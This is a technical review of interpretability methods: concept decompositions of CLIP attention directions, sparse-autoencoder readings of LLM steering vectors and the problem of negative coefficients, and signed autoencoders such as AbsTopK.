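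In the published lists, a concept similar to the others can add very little. The list for one reading direction is "ceiling floor" (0.177), "outdoor ceiling" (0.117), "ceiling under roof" (0.069), "something ceiling" (0.068) and "ceiling" (0.014). Some lists have only three or four entries, although Gentile and colleagues set K to 5. The refit gives a coefficient of zero to a concept that cannot reduce the error, and it can also drop an earlier choice that a later one makes redundant.

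### How to read "red telephone"

The concept list for the strongest writing direction of one head in the last layer is "pink red" (0.314), "red telephone" (0.157), "red and white factors" (0.150), "scarlet reds" (0.147) and "red background" (0.137). The sensible reading is that the direction stands for red, the only thing the five phrases share, whereas a reader of a SpLiCE list would take "red telephone" to mean that a telephone is involved.

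The arithmetic supports this reading. Suppose "red" makes up half of each phrase vector's squared length, and the other halves are unrelated to one another. Adding the vectors with the coefficients above reinforces the shared red part, which then accounts for about 81 percent of the squared length of the sum. A coherent list can therefore contain absent concepts without misleading anyone, because what the phrases have in common outweighs the telephone.

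This also lets a list express a concept that has no good entry of its own. The list for another direction contains "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which together plainly mean "two". The number of objects is one thing SpLiCE's residual might contain, and here a list of phrases identifies it in the model's weights.

However, text embeddings can be similar because of spelling as well as meaning. A list about outdoor places includes "outside budget", and a list about yellow includes "yellow press" and "yellow fever". These entries are as close to the theme in wording as the relevant ones, so the coherence term does not filter them out.

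### Coherence against cosine

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP, at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with plain pursuit and with top-k, which takes the k concepts most similar to v̂. Each method produced lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts. They measured fidelity as the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction, and interpretability as a coherence rating from 1 to 5 by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

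| Method | Coherence rating | Cosine with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | High | Low, and little better with more concepts |
| Plain pursuit | Low, even with five concepts | High |
| COMP | Between the two | Between the two |

The order was the same in all four layers. Gentile and colleagues call COMP's balance optimal, but that depends on how many points of coherence a given loss of cosine is worth, and users will differ on this. They did not test a simpler compromise, such as plain pursuit restricted to concepts that resemble the first choice, which might do as well.

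Fidelity was also high only in relative terms. Averaged over the four layers, the cosine stayed below 0.7 for every method, even with 50 concepts, so about half or more of the squared length remained unexplained. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions contain non-semantic noise, as Bhalla and colleagues did for SpLiCE. But part of the shortfall comes from mapping between two spaces, not from the concepts. They measure fidelity in the encoder's internal space, which has 1,024 dimensions, whereas the words are in a shared space of 768. Projecting a random direction into the shared space would keep about three quarters of its squared length, so even a perfect list could reach a cosine of only about 0.87. When mapping back to the internal space, they also leave out the inverse of a normalisation step, because including it gave worse results.

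A more basic weakness of the coherence rating is that it ignores the direction the concepts are supposed to explain. GPT-5-mini receives only the concepts and their coefficients, and rates how clearly they point to a single meaning. Five synonyms for "umbrella" would get the highest rating for any direction in the network. COMP also selects concepts for their similarity to one another, so it is almost guaranteed a higher coherence rating than plain pursuit. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the rating measures one part of plausibility, which people's judgements of similarity would measure more directly.

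The conference abstract of *From Weights to Concepts* calls the explanations "monosemantic", or single-meaning. A single-meaning list does not show that the direction itself has a single meaning, because COMP favours such lists for any direction. If a direction mixed red with telephones, plain pursuit's disjointed list would be more accurate. At λ = 0.3, however, COMP does not always produce a single-meaning list. One direction got "shirt arm" (0.304) followed by four phrases about tables, and Gentile and colleagues labelled another "steel + drink".

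In a second test, which does involve the directions, Gentile and colleagues retrieved the CC12M images whose internal representations were most similar to each direction. A language model then rated how well the images fitted that direction's list of concepts. SITH scored well, especially in the last layer, and better than TextSpan, an earlier method that describes whole heads from their activity on a large set of images. But the rating was lenient, because a list got full marks if two of the four images shared one of its themes. The test can show that a listed theme is present, but not that the list is complete. It also did not compare COMP with plain pursuit, so it provides no evidence that the coherence term makes the lists more accurate.

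### Both ends of a direction

The decomposition of W_VO leaves the sign of v open, because σuvᵀ is the same matrix as σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* mentions that v and −v are equally valid, but only when discussing a different measurement, and the ambiguity matters more for the concept lists. When a token has a negative inner product with u, the head writes a negative multiple of v. A non-negative list for v therefore describes only one of the two directions the head can write, and the software's arbitrary choice of sign determines which. If the coefficients were signed, reversing v would mostly just reverse the signs in the list, but with non-negative coefficients −v needs its own list, probably with different words.

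Some of the published pairs look like contrasts. In a head related to people, the strongest pair reads "women" and writes "men". In a head related to places, it reads rooms in a house and writes outdoor locations, and a colour head reads yellow and writes blue. Gentile and colleagues take such pairs as a sign that each head has a theme. Alternatively, the head may reduce what it reads, so that v points roughly towards −u. A non-negative list cannot express "less yellow" and would have to represent it as another concept, such as "blue". Measuring the cosine between u and v, or decomposing −v as well, would test this.

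The sign also complicates one of Gentile and colleagues' edits. To make CLIP less likely to retrieve violent or sexual material, they set σ to zero for directions with clearly unsafe lists and to −1 for moderately unsafe ones. They intended the negative value to push the representation away from unsafe content. But wherever the head used to write −v, it now writes +v, which is the unsafe end. The edit slightly raised the share of unsafe image queries for which the safe caption appeared in the top ten results, from 38.9 to 40.4 percent. For unsafe text queries, the corresponding rate rose from 29.3 to 29.5 percent. They did not test whether the reversed signs limited the improvement.

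### Accuracy and the Waterbirds edit

Like SpLiCE, SITH preserves classification better than geometry. Gentile and colleagues replaced the writing directions of the last layer with their reconstructions and found a negligible loss of zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and three more specialised datasets. This is a mild test because the other 23 layers were untouched, and the altered heads still read the same directions with the same strength. Gentile and colleagues also plot the right baseline, which is accuracy with all the heads in the layer switched off. The further this baseline falls below the original accuracy, the more informative the result is about the reconstructions.

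The edit on Waterbirds is stronger evidence. In this dataset, backgrounds are misleading clues to the type of bird. Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly the five-concept list for each of the 4,096 directions referred to an outdoor location. They then set σ to zero for every direction rated 3 or higher and ran zero-shot classification.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
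|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions removed, chosen with SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This intervention changes CLIP itself, whereas Bhalla and colleagues edited a reconstruction that had already lost the residual. The random control shows that the choice of directions matters, so the lists must be at least partly accurate about what the directions do. The result also limits how harmful the lists' omissions can be. Setting σ to zero removes the whole direction, including everything its list left out. If the removed directions had also carried much information about the birds, overall accuracy would probably have fallen, but it rose by nine points.

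The edit does not test the coherence term. It uses each list only to decide whether to keep a direction, so the exact coefficients and missing concepts don't matter much. TextSpan's coarser descriptions already achieved most of the gain. Top-k lists, which are even more coherent, might have identified the same directions. Plain pursuit might have too, or its mixed lists might have caused the judge to make errors. Repeating the edit with top-k and plain pursuit lists would show whether trading reconstruction for coherence makes an explanation more useful.

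### Choosing concepts along a tree

Another way to keep a list coherent is to fix in advance which concepts may appear together. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange concepts in a tree, such as animal, then mammal, then cat. Their method explains image embeddings, and it builds its dictionary from averages of CLIP image embeddings instead of words. Each entry is the difference between a concept and its parent. The entry for "polar bear" is the vector for "polar bear" minus the vector for "bear", which might stand for white fur. The entries along a path add up to the final concept:

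cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal).

The search starts at the top of the tree and considers only the children of the last concept chosen, so it cannot list both "animal" and "vehicle" at the same level. It keeps several partial paths at once so that an early mistake does not spoil every later choice.

Nguyen and colleagues score each list by precision, the share of listed concepts that are on the correct path for the image's class, and recall, the share of that path that is listed. This is a better check than a coherence rating because a coherent path to "dog" loses points when the picture shows a cat. On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their method beat ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit on both measures. Some of this advantage comes from the test's design, since the correct answer is always a path and only the tree search is restricted to paths.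 A single path would also omit the beach from a photograph of a dog on a beach, and the scoring would not count that as an error.

The method allows negative coefficients and picks the child whose entry has the largest absolute cosine with the residual. This causes a problem when a concept has exactly two children. Nguyen and colleagues compute a parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors, so the two entries, ½(c₁ − c₂) and ½(c₂ − c₁), are exact opposites. Their absolute cosines with the residual are always equal, and either one reduces the error by the same amount. If the two children are at the bottom of the tree, only the sign of the coefficient distinguishes the correct one, and precision and recall don't take signs into account. Requiring positive coefficients would settle the choice without increasing the reconstruction error.

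## Steering vectors: what a ban on negative coefficients hides

SITH's directions come from a model's weights and do not depend on any particular input. A steering vector is also a direction rather than the embedding of one input, but it comes from comparing inputs. Researchers add it to a language model's internal states, or activations, while the model writes, to make a behaviour such as flattery or refusal more or less likely. Because the vector lies in the same space as the activations, researchers have tried to interpret it with sparse autoencoders trained on them. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give two reasons why the resulting lists mislead, one of which is the ban on negative coefficients.

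### A difference of two sums

A popular recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that it will be less helpful to users on the free tier, and asks whether it consents to the change. One answer consents and the other refuses. Researchers append each answer in turn and record the activation a at the answer letter. They call the prompt that shows the desired behaviour positive and the other one negative. The steering vector is the average difference over the set of questions X:

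v = (1/|X|) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)],

where y₊ and y₋ are the two answers to question x. Anything that both prompts contribute equally cancels out.

A standard sparse autoencoder represents every activation as a sum of learned concept vectors with non-negative coefficients. If the positive prompt gives 0.7 consent + 0.3 question and the negative one gives 0.6 refusal + 0.3 question, the steering vector, which is their difference, is 0.7 consent − 0.6 refusal. In general, if C is the matrix of concept vectors and w₊ and w₋ are the two prompts' coefficients, then Cw₊ − Cw₋ = C(w₊ − w₋), so a coefficient is negative whenever its concept is more active on the negative prompt.

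Mayne and colleagues conclude that the true decomposition must contain both positive and negative coefficients, which is right for the decomposition that v inherits from the prompts. But as with "minus beach", a large dictionary may contain an unrelated concept whose vector is close to "minus refusal", so a list with only non-negative coefficients could fit v about as well as one with both signs.

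### Counting the negative features

Mayne and colleagues made their main vector from 290 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and tested it on another 50. They took the vector from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At that layer, the vector shifted the model's answers most. Their autoencoder came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models. It has 16,384 learned concepts, called features and identified by number, and about 173 of them are active at a time.

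They first encoded the positive and negative prompts separately. Of the features active on either side, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative prompts. When the autoencoder encodes the steering vector itself, it gives such features a coefficient of zero, as if they were irrelevant. Across the seven behaviours tested, between 44 (survival instinct) and 58 (corrigibility) of the 100 features with the largest average differences were more active on the negative prompts.

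Figures near one half are not very surprising. Swapping the positive and negative prompts turns v into −v and 51.2 percent into 48.8, so a behaviour can't have a low figure in both directions. Random differences between prompts would also split about evenly. The counts show that negative differences are about as common as positive ones, but not that the negative ones affect the model's behaviour.

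### How a negative feature turns into a false positive

Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector v should have a negative coefficient for it. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either set. Yet the autoencoder gives 14004 a coefficient of zero and 3517 a positive one, because the two features have a cosine similarity of −0.82.

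Let d₁ and d₂ be the unit vectors of features 14004 and 3517. Suppose, for illustration, that 14004 has an average activation of 10 on the negative prompts and 1 on the positive ones, and that nothing else differs. The steering vector is then v = −9d₁. Its inner product with d₁ is −9, which the encoder turns into zero. Its inner product with d₂ is −9 × −0.82 ≈ 7.4, so 3517 becomes active if its threshold is below 7.4. The best fit using 3517 alone, 7.4d₂, has a cosine of 0.82 with v and leaves about a third of v's squared length unexplained.

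Here the ban on negative coefficients causes the explanation to include an absent concept. Nobody has established why explanations of images include absent concepts, such as the chimney for the laptop photograph. In this case we can check the prompts, and 3517 was hardly active on either side of the subtraction.

Mayne and colleagues call "less 14004" the more natural reading, but add that the right reading may depend on where v is added. Adding v lowers 14004 if it is active in the model's current state, but otherwise may push the state towards 3517, and the model might respond differently. They did not test this. If they are right, no single list of concepts describes a steering vector for every input.

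### The zero-vector test

The other reason is that steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations. An encoder computes f(Wv + b), and its bias b suits activations of ordinary length. When the input v is short, the bias can determine the result almost entirely. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts. The table gives the five most active features for each vector.

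| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Features 4888 and 15603 also came first and second for the other six behaviours. Of the top five features for corrigibility, only 12695 could be informative about corrigibility.

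Lengthening v does not solve the problem, because rescaling cannot restore a component that the subtraction removed. Ordinary activations have a large negative component in the direction of feature 4888 whatever the text is about, and the encoder cancels it with a bias of 86.2. The activations for both prompts in a pair have this component, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the bias with nothing to cancel.

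The encoder's bias and the ban on negative coefficients are separate problems, and fixing one would leave the other. An encoder that allowed negative outputs but kept its bias would still report 4888 for a vector of zeros. Discarding the encoder and fitting v directly to the learned concept vectors would remove the bias, but if the coefficients had to be non-negative, the fit could still put 3517 in place of "minus 14004".

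### Decomposing first and subtracting afterwards

As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, subtracting the coefficients, and averaging the results. In the invented example, this gives −9 for feature 14004 and zero for 3517. The encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the resulting coefficients can be negative because the subtraction comes after the encoding.

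The price is that two reconstruction errors enter each difference. If r₊ and r₋ are the residuals of the two activations, then

a₊ − a₋ = C(w₊ − w₋) + (r₊ − r₋).

Suppose the autoencoder leaves a residual 30 percent as long as each activation, the two residuals in a pair are unrelated, and the difference between the activations is 20 percent as long as either one. The combined residual is then about 42 percent of an activation's length, twice as long as the difference the autoencoder is supposed to explain. Averaging over 290 pairs would shrink random errors about seventeenfold, but it would not remove errors that the autoencoder makes consistently on one side of the pairs. Such errors are plausible here because Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained mostly on the original Gemma model, while the steering vectors come from the instruction-tuned one.

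An earlier experiment gives some idea of how well the remedy works. Conmy and Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, studied a vector that makes GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, write about weddings. The vector is the model's activation on a sentence about talking constantly about weddings minus its activation on the same sentence with "do not" added. They passed each activation through an autoencoder and subtracted the outputs. The resulting vector steered worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.

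Conmy and Nanda also built a vector from only the ten strongest features at each position of the positive prompt. It improved drastically when they subtracted three to five features active only on the negative prompt. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence that negative coefficients can matter than any count is. But it concerns a single vector, and they could not explain why subtracting the first three features, which seemed to relate to the word "constantly", made such a difference.

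Banning negative coefficients does not always change the top features. The Alignment Forum post *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* decomposed a refusal vector from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using a version of gradient pursuit, a greedy method that fits the vector to the autoencoder's dictionary. This version sets negative coefficients to zero. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the results, which can produce negative coefficients, gave the same top two features. But for sycophancy in the Gemma models, no sparse combination of features reproduced the original vector's effect.

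### What later methods do with the negative half

Subtracting the codes of contrasting prompts has since become a common step in building steering vectors, though several methods then discard the negative differences. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, applied this subtraction to Gemma 2 and published some of the signed lists. Their list for "love" has +3.09 for expressions of love, −1.58 for expressions of indifference and −1.49 for disdain. These negative entries are easy to understand because the subtracted examples were statements such as "I don't care". An image decomposition that includes "minus tiger" has no subtracted examples to help explain the negative entry.

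The negative entries also depend heavily on which examples are subtracted. In the list for conspiracy theories, descriptions of the weather have a coefficient of −1.65, and one of the subtracted examples was a weather forecast. The entry may correctly describe the difference between the two sets of sentences, but it doesn't help explain conspiracy theories.

Soo and colleagues found that negative features often made steering worse, so they left them out of the final method. They suggest that texts expressing a concept resemble one another while texts without it vary widely, so suppressing many negative features may remove patterns the model needs to write coherently. Their detailed comparison covered two behaviours, with ten generated texts per setting. The positive-only vectors still did well on a score that multiplies success at producing the behaviour by coherence. They averaged 0.47 on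 the 2B model and 0.40 on the 9B model, compared with 0.22 and 0.27 for plain mean differences.

This success does not show that the negative half of the original vector was irrelevant. Soo and colleagues wanted a better steering vector, and a better vector can be a poor explanation of the one it replaces. Mayne and colleagues had instead required that a vector built from the subtracted codes have the same properties as the original to count as an interpretation of it.

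Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, also inspected only the features with positive differences. Using 50 prompt pairs per behaviour on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report that a language model judged over 93.6 percent of the captured features irrelevant to the behaviour. Many negative differences are presumably noise as well, which is another reason not to rely on counts. Wang and colleagues refine the original steering vector by subtracting the irrelevant features and adding relevant ones that it lacked. On 50 corrigibility questions, the success rate was 98 percent with the refined vector, 86 percent with the original and 88 percent without steering. The refined vector still includes the original vector's negative components, so they still affect the model, although Wang and colleagues never examined them when selecting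 features.

Work from late 2026 is divided on whether to keep features with negative differences. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) keeps only the features with the largest positive differences, while a baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also keeps those with the most negative.

Other researchers change how they find the coefficients. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) studied task vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. Encoding these vectors directly produced mostly irrelevant features and weakened their effect. Optimising the coefficients instead cut the number of active features by 50 to 80 percent while preserving the effect.

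### Learning concepts from the differences themselves

An autoencoder trained on difference vectors avoids the mismatch between steering vectors and its training data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) does this with an encoder that has no ReLU, so coefficients can be negative. One of its examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five attributes. Reversing the pair reverses the difference vector, and a signed code can represent this by flipping the signs of the same three concepts' coefficients.

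Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this method recovers the true concept changes up to order and scale. Activations must be a linear function of the concepts, and the vectors of the concepts that vary must be linearly independent. The pairs must also be diverse, meaning that for each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must together change all the others. The scale factor can be negative, so the theorem does not determine which end of a concept counts as positive. The diversity condition is a problem for ordinary steering data. If consent rises and refusal falls in every corrigibility pair, the theorem does not guarantee that the method can separate "more consent" from "less refusal".

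Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, also train on differences but keep the coefficients non-negative, so their autoencoder needs separate vectors for opposite changes. It has only 16 concepts, with about four active at a time. For differences between medical and general text, the concepts include cell signalling and medical treatment. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested each concept by steering with it and asking a language model what had changed in the answers. Across two models and two layers, the descriptions for a single concept had an average similarity of 0.33 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the plain mean difference. Filtering out unclear concepts explains part of this gain. The test shows that many of the concepts have consistent effects, but not that their non-negative sum faithfully explains the original vector.

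### From differences to ordinary activations

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the work of Mayne and colleagues among several negative results for sparse autoencoders. That work is weak evidence against non-negative coefficients for ordinary activations, because its argument assumes that activations are non-negative sums, and the negative signs come only from subtracting one sum from another. Feature 3517 was rarely active on the real prompts, so its false activation appeared when the encoder received a kind of vector it had not been trained on. AbsTopK addresses the separate question of whether signed coefficients would also describe ordinary activations better.

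The result applies more directly to other vectors that are differences, such as SpLiCE's centred image embedding. Most of that embedding's negative coefficients would be so small that the lasso would set them to zero. In a steering pair, however, the negative prompt can contain a concept at full strength, so that concept's negative coefficient can be as large as any positive one. Allowing negative coefficients could therefore matter much more for steering vectors than it did for SpLiCE.

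## AbsTopK: sparse autoencoders with signed coefficients

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue that signed coefficients suit both ordinary activations and the differences between them. They attribute some weaknesses of sparse autoencoders to the ban on negative coefficients, and propose an autoencoder, AbsTopK, that allows them. Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether this improves reconstruction, and suggest that few features have opposite meanings for positive and negative coefficients.

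### The ban as an optional condition

Zhu and colleagues derive the usual encoders from the problem that a sparse autoencoder approximates. Let z be an activation minus the constant vector that the decoder adds, and let C be the dictionary. The ideal coefficients w minimise

½‖Cw − z‖² + λR(w),

where the penalty R favours sparse lists. The proximal gradient method solves such problems by repeating two moves. It takes a step that reduces the squared error, which gives a provisional vector u. It then replaces u with the vector w that minimises

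½‖w − u‖² + λR(w),

a compromise between staying close to u and having a low penalty.

If the method starts from w = 0 and takes a step of size 1, the first u is Cᵀz, the inner products of z with all the concept vectors. A sparse autoencoder's encoder performs this one step and stops, except that it learns a matrix and a bias to use in place of Cᵀ. The function f that makes its code sparse is the second move, and the choice of penalty determines f:

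| Autoencoder | Penalty, with no negative coefficients allowed | What f does to the entries of u |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | λ times the sum of the coefficients | Subtracts λ from each, then sets negative results to zero |
| JumpReLU | λ times the number of non-zero coefficients | Keeps those of at least √(2λ) and sets the rest to zero |
| TopK | At most k non-zero coefficients | Keeps the k largest, except any that are negative |

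The JumpReLU threshold comes from comparing the error from setting an entry u to zero, ½u², with the penalty for keeping it, λ. The entry is kept once u reaches √(2λ). TopK can keep only k entries, and dropping the smallest ones adds the least error.

In all three cases, the constraint that coefficients be nonnegative is separate from the penalty. Without this constraint, dropping an entry of −1.8 adds as much error as dropping one of +1.8. TopK then becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and leaves their signs unchanged. The derivation shows that sparsity does not require the constraint, but it does not establish which version describes activations better.

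### TopK and AbsTopK on the same vector

Suppose the encoder computes u = (2.0, −1.8, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3) for five concepts, and k is 2.

| Function | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| ReLU with λ = 0.5 | (1.5, 0, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| TopK | (2.0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK | (2.0, −1.8, 0, 0, 0) |

If the five concept vectors are at right angles to each other and z is exactly their sum weighted by the coefficients in u, TopK leaves 42 percent of z's squared length unexplained and AbsTopK leaves 13 percent.

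The comparison is unfair to TopK, because training would probably have given it a different dictionary. If its dictionary also contained the negative of the second concept, as the doubled dictionary [C, −C] does, TopK would keep 2.0 and 1.8 and reconstruct z as well as AbsTopK does.

### One axis or two features

Zhu and colleagues mainly object that banning negative coefficients splits concepts with two ends, such as man and woman or positive and negative sentiment. If d is the direction from "woman" to "man", a signed code can represent both ends as multiples of d. A non-negative code needs one feature for d and another for −d, or it can represent only one end.

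How many vectors a non-negative dictionary wastes by storing opposite directions separately depends on what else it contains. Suppose the activation for "man" is p + d and the one for "woman" is p − d, where p stands for "person". A signed dictionary needs two vectors, p and d, and a non-negative one needs a third, −d. The same d could also separate "king" from "queen", so the signed dictionary saves one vector per axis, regardless of how many word pairs share that axis. But a non-negative dictionary could instead store p + d and p − d as two features, "man" and "woman". It would then also need only two vectors, and each word would activate one concept instead of the two required by the signed code. With a fixed limit on active concepts, the signed code could therefore do worse.

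The example also shows why a learned dictionary can work when CLIP's word vectors do not. CLIP's vectors for antonyms share a component like p, so they are not negatives of each other, but training can give the dictionary a separate vector for d.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2026) show one such feature, number 15741, in their ICLR slides on *AbsTopK*. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The man who had traveled across" and "The woman who had traveled across". In every pair shown, the feature had a positive coefficient on "man" and a negative one on "woman". This demonstrates that AbsTopK can learn a two-ended feature, but a few hand-written sentences don't show what else activates feature 15741 or how common such features are.

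### Results on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many concepts as the activations had dimensions. For TopK and AbsTopK, the number of active concepts, k, was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. This gave 51 to 256 active concepts, too many to realistically read in full. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error for most models and most values of k.

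They then ran six tasks from SAEBench, a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. The table gives averages over the eight layers, calculated from their scores. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | What a high score requires | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Changing a few features removes dangerous biological knowledge and little else | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
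| Absorption | A general feature stays active when a more specific one applies | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting one class's features harms only that class's classifier | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| RAVEL | Changing a city's country leaves its language alone | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
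| Sparse probing | A few features are enough to classify a text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one. But most of the average gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03, and the scores have no error bars. The clearest gains are in spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) chose not to use either task in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* because an audit earlier that year had raised doubts about the reliability of both.

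A separate steering test measured safety with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with an AbsTopK feature raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the exam score from 77.3 to 75.9. Steering with a TopK feature gave scores of 78.2 and 75.2, and steering with a mean-difference vector, which requires labelled examples, gave 80.6 and 75.8. Across the four layers tested, AbsTopK beat both other autoencoders on both measures. It beat the mean-difference vector on safety in only one layer, but matched or exceeded it on the exam in all four.

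Zhu and colleagues conclude that signed codes are more interpretable, but they did not ask people to judge the features. They also left out SAEBench's automated interpretability score, in which a language model judges explanations of features, because other researchers had questioned its reliability. Their evidence is the man-woman example and tests of how well features support probing and editing. Because those tests include interventions, they help show whether the features are useful for controlling a model. They do not measure plausibility, since a feature can work very well for steering even if nobody can name it.

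### Conflicting results on reconstruction

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared TopK and AbsTopK using the same training recipe, with 4,096 concepts and 40 active at a time. AbsTopK's signed coefficients raised the squared error by 7 percent on the language model Pythia-160M, from 0.166 with TopK to 0.177, and by 8 percent on the image network DINOv2, from 0.217 to 0.235.

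AbsTopK also did worse than TopK on all four downstream measures that Nelson and colleagues computed for Pythia-160M. On spurious correlation removal, where it had one of its clearest wins in the earlier study, it scored 0.330 against 0.381 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this task may favour TopK because deleting a concept means setting its coefficient to zero, and in a non-negative code zero clearly means absence. But Zhu and colleagues deleted concepts the same way, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

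Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training procedure may explain the reconstruction errors, but they do not test which difference matters. One candidate is the loss term they add to revive concepts that have stopped being active. A non-negative dictionary needs more vectors than a signed one to cover the same axes, so it may benefit more from having them all in use. If many concepts in Zhu and colleagues' TopK models were inactive, AbsTopK would have looked better by comparison.

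The data may also matter. AbsTopK reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.318 on artificial activations, which Nelson and colleagues built from random concept vectors. But they drew the coefficients from a distribution symmetric around zero, so about half were negative and a signed code was bound to have an advantage. Real activations may contain far fewer concepts that occur with both signs.

Wieciech and colleagues built a signed version of the gated autoencoder, in which separate parts of the encoder determine whether a concept is active and how strongly. On the output of one of Pythia-1B's feed-forward layers, with 64 active concepts, AbsTopK explained 66.6 percent of the variance, the ordinary non-negative gated autoencoder 71.1 percent, and the signed gated one 74.1 percent. AbsTopK explained the least variance even though all its concepts were in use, while 74 percent of the concepts in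 the non-negative autoencoder never became active. Other design choices can evidently matter more than whether coefficients are signed.

They come closest to isolating the sign's effect by comparing signed and non-negative gated autoencoders with equally large dictionaries, at three places in each of two language models. The signed version explained 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points more of the variance in the feed-forward outputs, and 0.6 and 0.8 points less in the attention outputs. In the residual stream, the running state that each layer adds to, the difference was at most 0.2 points. Zhu and colleagues experimented on the residual stream, so their larger gains probably came from something other than the sign alone.

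### When different lists fit equally well

Nelson and colleagues care more about whether training an autoencoder twice gives the same concepts than about which autoencoder has the lowest error. They prove that even a fixed dictionary may not determine which concepts are active. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder with at most k active concepts can be replaced by another that reconstructs every input equally well but activates different concepts on some inputs.

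Their construction puts four concept vectors in one plane. With invented names, take

red = (1, 0), round = (0, 1), apple = (0.89, 0.45), tomato = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) can be written with no residual as either 1 red + 1 round or 0.75 apple + 0.75 tomato. Each sum uses two concepts, and the two sums have no concept in common. Banning negative coefficients would not rule out either sum, because all four coefficients are positive. For the activation (1, 0), which is either 1 red or 1.49 apple − 0.75 tomato, the ban would rule out the second option.

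The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Nelson and colleagues construct one in which all the concept vectors lie in a single k-dimensional subspace, which would be very unusual for a trained dictionary. Whether trained dictionaries have the same problem depends on how much their concepts overlap.

A classical condition, the restricted isometry property, rules the problem out. It requires that

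(1 − δ)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Cw‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖w‖²

for every sufficiently sparse w, with some δ below 1. In other words, a sparse combination of concepts must be about as long as its list of coefficients, so concepts cannot cancel out. To see why this makes lists unique, suppose w and w′ give the same reconstruction. Then C(w − w′) = 0, so by the left-hand inequality w − w′ must be zero as well. In the fruit example, the difference between the lists is (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75). Its squared length is 3.1, but the combination it describes is the zero vector, so the condition fails.

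With thousands of concepts, there are too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version that applies only to combinations the data produce. For any two inputs, the inequality must hold for every combination of the concepts active on either one. A dictionary in which "apple" and "tomato" are never active could pass. A dictionary that uses both d and −d fails because the two sum to zero, which is one reason Nelson and colleagues build on AbsTopK.

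Under this condition, two independently trained autoencoders must have nearly the same concept vectors and coefficients, apart from the order and signs of the concepts. The theorem also requires the coefficients to vary freely and, for each concept, two inputs whose lists share only that concept. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak and replaced it.

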